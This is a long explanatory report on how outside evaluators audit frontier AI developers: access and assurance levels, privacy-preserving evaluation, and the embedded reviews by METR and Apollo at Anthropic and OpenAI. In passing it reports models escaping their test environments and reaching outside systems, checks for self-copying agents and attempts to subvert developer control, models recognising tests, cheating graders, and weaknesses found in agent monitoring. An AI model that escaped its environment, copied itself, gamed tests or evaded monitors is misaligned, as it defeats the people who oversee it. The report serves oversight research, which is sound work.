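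*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, MINT Research's digest of work on AI oversight, describes Apollo Research's proposal for assessing training runs in three tiers. In the first, evaluators would examine intermediate checkpoints. In the second, they would see the fine-tuning data, then the reinforcement-learning tasks and reward models, and then the model's attempts at those tasks. In the third, they would review the developer's own conduct, including each change of course during the run, what staff had seen and how they responded. The first tier requires access only to models, while the other two require most of the training record and a good part of the build record.

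### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what evaluators can see. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on the result. The cost figures are their own rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between a company's documents and what it does |
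| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless work and cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a determined opponent | Completely new tricks, and chips altered before delivery |

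At AAL-1, auditors query the model, read a limited set of documents and mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff, and read records of decisions and past incidents. They also check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. AAL-3 auditors can look at anything that concerns them and follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, checks for hardware tampering, and several audit teams that don't depend on one another.

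Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. This is a problem for arms control, because they think an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4.

A high assurance level is also easy to misread, because it describes how confident auditors are in their conclusion, which could be that the system is dangerous. A customer who saw only "AAL-3" on a product would know that auditors had examined it thoroughly, but not what they had found.

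The price of AAL-2 is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but a small developer might not be able to afford it. This is one reason to require less from companies whose models can do less harm.

### What more access is worth

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests the usual assumption that an auditor with more access will do a better job. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, using its size as the measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

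In one task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. If the queries are independent, making 25 times as many reduces the random error in an average to a fifth, and looking inside the model doesn't have the same effect.

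Another task gave the opposite result. Here a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The measure was the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the model's layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. A developer can easily substitute one plausible answer for another, but faking all the internal activity that should have produced the substitute is harder.

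The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal activity | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Having thirty times as many transcripts helped slightly less than seeing the activity of a single layer. In three of the four models, each further layer added an average of 0.01 or less. A company that refuses to hand over its weights might agree to share the activity of one layer, and for this task the auditor would lose little.

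The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and scores for two models were close to 0.50 on one kind of lie. Adding transcripts often lowered scores slightly, probably because the probes learned features specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor with excellent access could therefore confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

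Two of the three tasks used tiny models, and in all three the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others use the same method to measure the value of documents, logs and training data, but they did not do so themselves. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiment with malicious fine-tuning, in which reading the training data helped an AI auditor far more than questioning the models. The access auditors should get seems to depend on what they are trying to find out, so a law that set one level for every audit would give some auditors too much and others too little.

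### Competitors, attackers and private lives

AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their training methods secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for the same performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8) to match the leader's performance. A leaked description of the leader's training could save it most of that computing.

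Companies already share valuable secrets when they have to. Before a merger, a firm may let a "clean team" read its confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated space or computer system, on condition that its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to work similarly, with only some of the team allowed to see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises.

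Auditors can still remember what they read. Someone who assesses three competitors may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Dividing the work among auditors and requiring them to wait before joining an AI company reduce this risk but do not remove it.

Staged access can help as well. Apollo suggests that a pilot could start with an outdated training run, whose methods have lost much of their value. Evaluators could also send their tests to the developer, which would run them and return the scores. That protects the developer well, but the evaluators have to trust it to report the scores honestly.

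Security is a more serious objection, because a leak could hurt people outside the company. Knowing the thresholds of a model's safety filters would make them easier to get round, and a version without safeguards could help with a cyberattack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report produced by the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, lists seven kinds of risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its answers, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after it should have ended.

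Most of these problems have familiar remedies. Evaluators can work through an interface on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave. The developer can set evaluators' accounts to expire automatically, limit them to what evaluators need to see, and log what evaluators do. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system that lets evaluators measure a model's internal activity without seeing the raw weights and limits how much information can leave.

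Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the security risks of their first two levels of access with existing methods. They are more cautious about the third, since full access to a model's internals makes it easier to reconstruct the model. Each additional evaluator also adds a password that a thief could steal. These risks are a good reason to limit deep access to a few well-protected organisations, but not to withhold it entirely.

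Hurel and colleagues warn that overly strict restrictions on access can centralise power and stifle important research. If only three organisations may look inside a model, whoever chooses them also partly decides what the world will learn about it.

Training data also contains details about people who never agreed to share them. A developer may hold users' posts, photographs or messages, and European privacy law may prevent it from sharing these even with a well-meaning outsider, let alone publishing them. An auditor usually doesn't need to read personal material, because an agreed program can search the data on the developer's machines and return only counts or anonymised samples.

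Membership queries need some safeguards too. If a dataset contained medical files, someone could submit a neighbour's record to find out whether the neighbour had been a patient. A developer could limit queries to people who show that the document is theirs, but this would make the service slower and less useful to researchers.

### Would staff stop writing things down?

Wide access could also make the records less informative. An engineer who expects a journalist or a hostile lawyer to read a log may write "adjusted grader" instead of "the model has been cheating for a week". Staff may move difficult conversations to the telephone, and managers may avoid commissioning a test whose result would look bad.

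This objection is hard to dismiss because nobody can easily count the honest remarks people decided not to write. It applies mainly to opinions, warnings and reasons. A machine can record that a run restarted from step 4,000 or that grader 4 replaced grader 3, and the entry will be the same whoever will read it. A company can also refuse to let a run continue until a named person has written down the reason.

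For the rest, the best protection is probably to limit who reads the entries. Auditors could see frank notes in full and publish only their conclusions, while the full audit report goes to the company's board and, where necessary, a regulator. This works only if auditors are free to publish conclusions the company dislikes, and in 2026 companies and evaluators argued over who should control redactions.

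Lawmakers could also penalize a company less for honestly recording a mistake than for having no record. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors should assume the worst about anything a company refuses to show them without giving a good reason, as financial auditors often do. This would give evaluators some leverage. Most evaluations are currently voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part.

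### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators also have secrets, although discussions of confidentiality usually concern the company's. A developer that sees the questions in a safety test could train its next model on them, and some questions are too dangerous to circulate.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private, and R the information that it requires from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when both of these overlaps contain something:

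P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs to know exactly which model version it is testing, but the owner may prefer not to reveal this. The owner wants to be sure that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, and the simplest way to check is to read every prompt.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how a company that knows a test well can cheat it. Software in some of its cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and weakened the emission controls when it detected no test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect an evaluation, because it usually knows when one is happening and it runs the model on its own servers.

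Keeping tests from the developer can make them less effective. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can offer much of this help by giving evaluators more information and deeper access. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would remain more independent.

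Many technical proposals protect only the company. Evaluators who use a developer's interface generally have to trust the developer's promise not to keep their prompts, and published schemes for audits with zero-knowledge proofs assumed the system's owner could see the whole audit.

Previously, according to Google DeepMind (2026), either evaluators had to hand over their questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. In a pilot in the summer of 2026 that avoided both, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with prompts that Google could not read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

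The test ran in an enclave, the protected area of a secure processor. The encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave only after both sides had approved the code and the hardware had produced a signed record of what was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers to its prompts.

Neither side wanted to show the other all its code. MINT Research explains that OpenMined and its partners designed a solution that let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could accept code without reading it because the code had no way to send the prompts to Google.

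The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Outsiders could not inspect some of Google's code or check it against the list, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement about what was running. AVERI trusted Google enough for that to be reasonable, but a hostile government would not. The pilot's model also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many.

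Encryption added under 5 per cent to the pilot's computing, according to the technical report, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. Nobody published a safety score, so readers learned that the method worked but not how the model scored.

Secret tests also make it harder to tell whether the evaluators are any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could examine evaluators' methods on everyone's behalf, and that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive areas.

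### Publishing nearly everything

A July 2026 proposal called total research transparency would let the public see almost all research on the most advanced AI as it happens, including the algorithms, code, documents, and records of experiments and training runs. The proposal is part of a plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.

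The plan separates the data centres where companies train and study models from those that only run approved models for customers. In the research centres, one database would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some datasets and some of the training settings, and no person could read it directly. Everything else would go into a second database, from which anyone could request material. A public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the building. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres to run experiments on checkpoints. Most ordinary chatbot conversations would stay private, but uses in dangerous fields, such as research that could help someone cause a pandemic, would not.

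The main reason for this openness is to help governments make better decisions. Officials who want to know whether a training method is safe now mostly have to ask the people who hope to profit from it. If the evidence were public, academics, rival companies and critics could examine each safety case and find its mistakes. Many more researchers could also study the newest models.

Supporters of public logs also argue that secrecy drives companies to race. Suppose a company could make its model more capable by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. At present, the company may adopt the method because it fears that a competitor will do so first. If everyone could see and copy the method at once, giving up readable reasoning wouldn't gain anyone much of a lead. Supporters also say public logs would make it harder for a company or a government to train a model with a hidden loyalty,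 because it would have to hide the evidence from anyone who chose to look, rather than from a few overworked inspectors.

Supporters of full publication accept that it would leak algorithms to secret projects. Their very rough guess is about 67 per cent of new algorithmic progress. They expect 47 per cent to leak even if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and auditors published edited reports, mostly through what people remember when they go home. Confining researchers to the site might reduce this to 14 per cent. On these guesses, full publication would leak 20 percentage points more than edited reports without confinement.

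To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second. The limit alone would only delay a thief, who could extract a one-terabyte model in about 12 days if they could buy the whole channel and disguise the contents. The plan's supporters also admit that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, because they could not keep the results quiet.

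Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mainly on whether bad decisions by governments are a greater danger than secret projects that use the published methods. The supporters fear bad decisions more. Their argument is strongest if the two governments can find and watch most of the world's large data centres, because an algorithm is much less useful to someone with no chips to run it on. Without such an agreement, a company that published its methods would help its competitors and have no assurance that any of them would do the same.

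Even this plan withholds some of the material auditors would most want. The public could read the reward code and the staff's discussions, but not all the training data, so they might not be able to trace a fault like Anthropic's imaginary chicken company to its source. Someone with permission to search the closed database would have to do that.

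## What happened when evaluators were let inside the companies?

In the autumn of 2025, outside evaluators mostly worked from documents that AI companies chose to send them. A year later, six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company computers. METR, which also investigated the intrusion into Hugging Face, had taken part in most of the steps toward this closer access. Its published work is a good guide to what outsiders learned from the access and how much of it they could share.

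### Reviewing a company's own argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early outside check on such an argument. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expected this to hold for some future models too. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare the full text with the version Anthropic planned to publish.

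In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews. If it had published only the second, readers might not have seen any criticism that Anthropic had since addressed. METR used an unredacted copy of the report and its own evidence, including its measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from unreleased tests.

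According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR found the risk low. Its main worries were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was well aligned, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour. A reviewer can raise such doubts after reading a report but can rarely settle them without access to the model's reasoning, its internal activity or logs of its use.

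METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. A model that could do research without people might speed up the development of dangerous technologies. Anthropic argued in its report that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low, but METR did not think the report supported this conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. A small sample can be a serious problem on its own. If 30 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to about 10 per cent of all staff could still disagree, by the rule of three.

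Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR probably noticed because it had seen more than the published summary. The report relied heavily on internal evidence, including research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress, and METR had received some of this through other work with the company. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

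The most important objection was to the question Anthropic had asked, which was whether a model could automate research completely. A model could speed up research a great deal, and so create some of the same danger, well before that point.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, such as the results of METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

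Reviews like these work only if the developer is honest. METR could find gaps in an argument and ask about them, but a dishonest developer could leave an awkward test out of both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer who reads only what the company sends would have little chance of noticing.

Anthropic also had final approval over publication. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid, wrote the first draft of a summary and then let Anthropic review and edit the text before signing off on it. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, and ten working days to query the model and read its reasoning.

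*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens published reviews as evidence, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed.

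### One month at four companies

The evaluator METR built the argument itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm, for example by setting up unauthorised copies of themselves.

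The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine private evidence about how staff kept agents under control. METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work.

Each company received a private report. The companies then decided which parts of their private evidence METR could publish, but METR kept editorial control. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the public report. The main weakness was the short period, since a company can change its models and monitoring within weeks.

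### The promises of September

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems or got beyond their test environments. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down. His first concern was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. He also committed Anthropic to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

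Six days later more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on how to make such arrangements credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five demands:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies, keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on what they find.
- Companies should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
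- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact material only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to employees one to one.

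Some signatories run organisations that could win this kind of work, so they have an interest in the terms. Many others are academics with less to gain. The letter also says that embedding should complement, not replace, greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for frontier models. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from all three.

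The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text is one page long, which leaves little room for the details in the Forum's letter, such as what an auditor may see or publish. A company could probably honour it by hiring an auditor who reads a few documents and reports privately to the board.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, some of the most useful evidence was in staff conversations and messages, which an auditor who only tested the models would not have seen.

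In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that they could achieve very little if evaluators lacked access or staff, or if their findings had no influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or disprove.

### METR moves in

Anthropic was the first to announce an arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic supplied the six team members with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use the company's tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*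 (2026). This access is close to what the Forum had asked for.

Anthropic also gave up its veto. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that METR can publish its conclusions about the safety of Anthropic's models even if the company dislikes them. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

Anthropic explained that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions and reasoning, with whatever evidence they could share. Anthropic said the evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

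Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter in addition to access. Repeatability is difficult here because nobody outside the company can rerun an analysis of secret data.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

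METR had started its most ambitious assessment before any of the September promises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, concerns how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup comes from AI.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, or about six months of one person's time. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

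The evaluators held about 15 interviews with staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. They got more than they had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance. The assessment therefore shows unusually clearly what outsiders can learn from a company's records and staff without testing the system themselves.

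For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared two rates of improvement:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025

Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast as they had before, gaining as much in 12 months as they would have in about 23 months at the earlier pace.

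The figure is less certain than its 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because the interval allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave a result of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

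Access changed this calculation. Based on released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at much the same pace. Adding the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put models the company never released on the same timeline as the others.

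METR also considered other evidence, much of it secret. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They listed reasons why this estimate might be too high or too low. For example, progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks.

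### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. Doubling the pace of progress adds an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace to each year, so AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of that extra year. By this simple calculation, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

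The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but other explanations were harder to rule out. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR judged that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

Interviews helped explain how AI might speed up research. One researcher said staff had left some ideas untested when each could take up to two days to program, but now tried far more with AI's help. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence about the company as a whole. A person who writes code in an hour instead of 12 may still have to wait a week for a training run, and the experiment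 may prove useless.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, forecasts, and details of what might slow progress down.

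Anthropic's removal of the bottleneck analysis is especially awkward for readers. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is one of the more alarming conclusions in the assessment. Without the analysis, a sceptic can't check whether METR overlooked a bottleneck or gave too much weight to a hopeful forecast.

METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions probably do more harm here than if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because outside readers are more likely to add something when experts can reasonably disagree. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

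Anthropic also changed the scope of the work midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders know this only because METR was able to disclose it. An ordinary audit report might have left the subject out without comment, and few readers would have questioned the omission.

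### A public figure and a private one

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements about how much AI had sped up its work with what it had written internally. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that its most capable models wrote a large majority of the code added to its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

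The private version of the same risk report was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

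The public statement was true of Anthropic's estimate of 1.97, but would also have been true of 1.2. A reader who assumed about 1.3 would have badly misjudged how close the company thought it was. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for caution because it suspected its estimate was too high, but it could have published the estimate and said so. The public got a better idea in late September, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

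METR could spot the difference because it had both versions, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators read unredacted documents.

METR used the same comparison in a second report published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as the work of colleagues, went further. After reading it alongside Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra thought the company had apparently already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

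This is a more serious disagreement than the one in May, when METR found fault with Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. An early-warning threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model crosses it, and a company that judges its own models has a reason to decide that a borderline one is still below the threshold.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It described the agreements as a first phase, focused mainly on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

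Apollo's arrangement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and flagged behaviour |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, covering methods, conclusions and limitations |
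| Redaction | Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke them into trying, that they have not tried while staff were using them, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

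The list of records for Apollo's first stage covers much of what Apollo needs, including notes of when staff intervened in training. The list does not explicitly mention graders, but Apollo would presumably want to see them, since it can hardly judge what training encouraged without knowing what earned a high score.

The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a grader saw the model's reasoning by mistake for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the run's logs. There is a good case for this rule, because employees misremember things and a published error could be hard to correct. But conversations are one of the few ways to learn about events that were never logged, and OpenAI can decline to confirm what its staff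 said about them.

Apollo Research is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses a request and how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can also disclose redactions and identify questions it was unable to assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights, and Apollo considers them an essential part of the deal. Readers of its reports should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look, although the missing evidence itself may stay hidden.

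At OpenAI, METR will instead look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run, but it can't follow leads into other runs during this phase.

The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research earlier spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the monitoring in place up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. A follow-up test might show whether the patches worked.

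Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. Even so, one organisation may find it hard both to help debug a model and to tell the public whether to trust it.

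### A narrower promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged on 12 September. That access would let evaluators look around and decide for themselves what matters. Under the agreements, they see selected models, selected records and, in METR's case, a single run. OpenAI said it was fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to something broader. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

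OpenAI's principle that access should depend on what each assessment requires makes sense for security. An evaluator studying a model's reasoning doesn't need customers' messages. But people often can't tell what an investigation requires until it has begun. METR needed more transcripts than OpenAI first supplied for the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators in the new pilots may also have to ask for more, so much depends on how OpenAI responds.

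Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the original promise, but generous access does not guarantee much public evidence. In the November assessment, the evaluators at Anthropic saw more than they expected but could publish only part of it. A narrower assessment with fewer redactions could leave the public better informed about one subject, as the four-company pilot perhaps did in May. That pilot mostly covered how companies control their agents, and information about that may be less valuable to competitors than figures on how quickly training methods are improving.

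### Redaction and independence

Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

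This argument is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrecy. If AI is already speeding up research, a published account of how Anthropic uses it could speed up everyone else, which people who want slower development are trying to avoid. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how many of them the company would have made for safety alone. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

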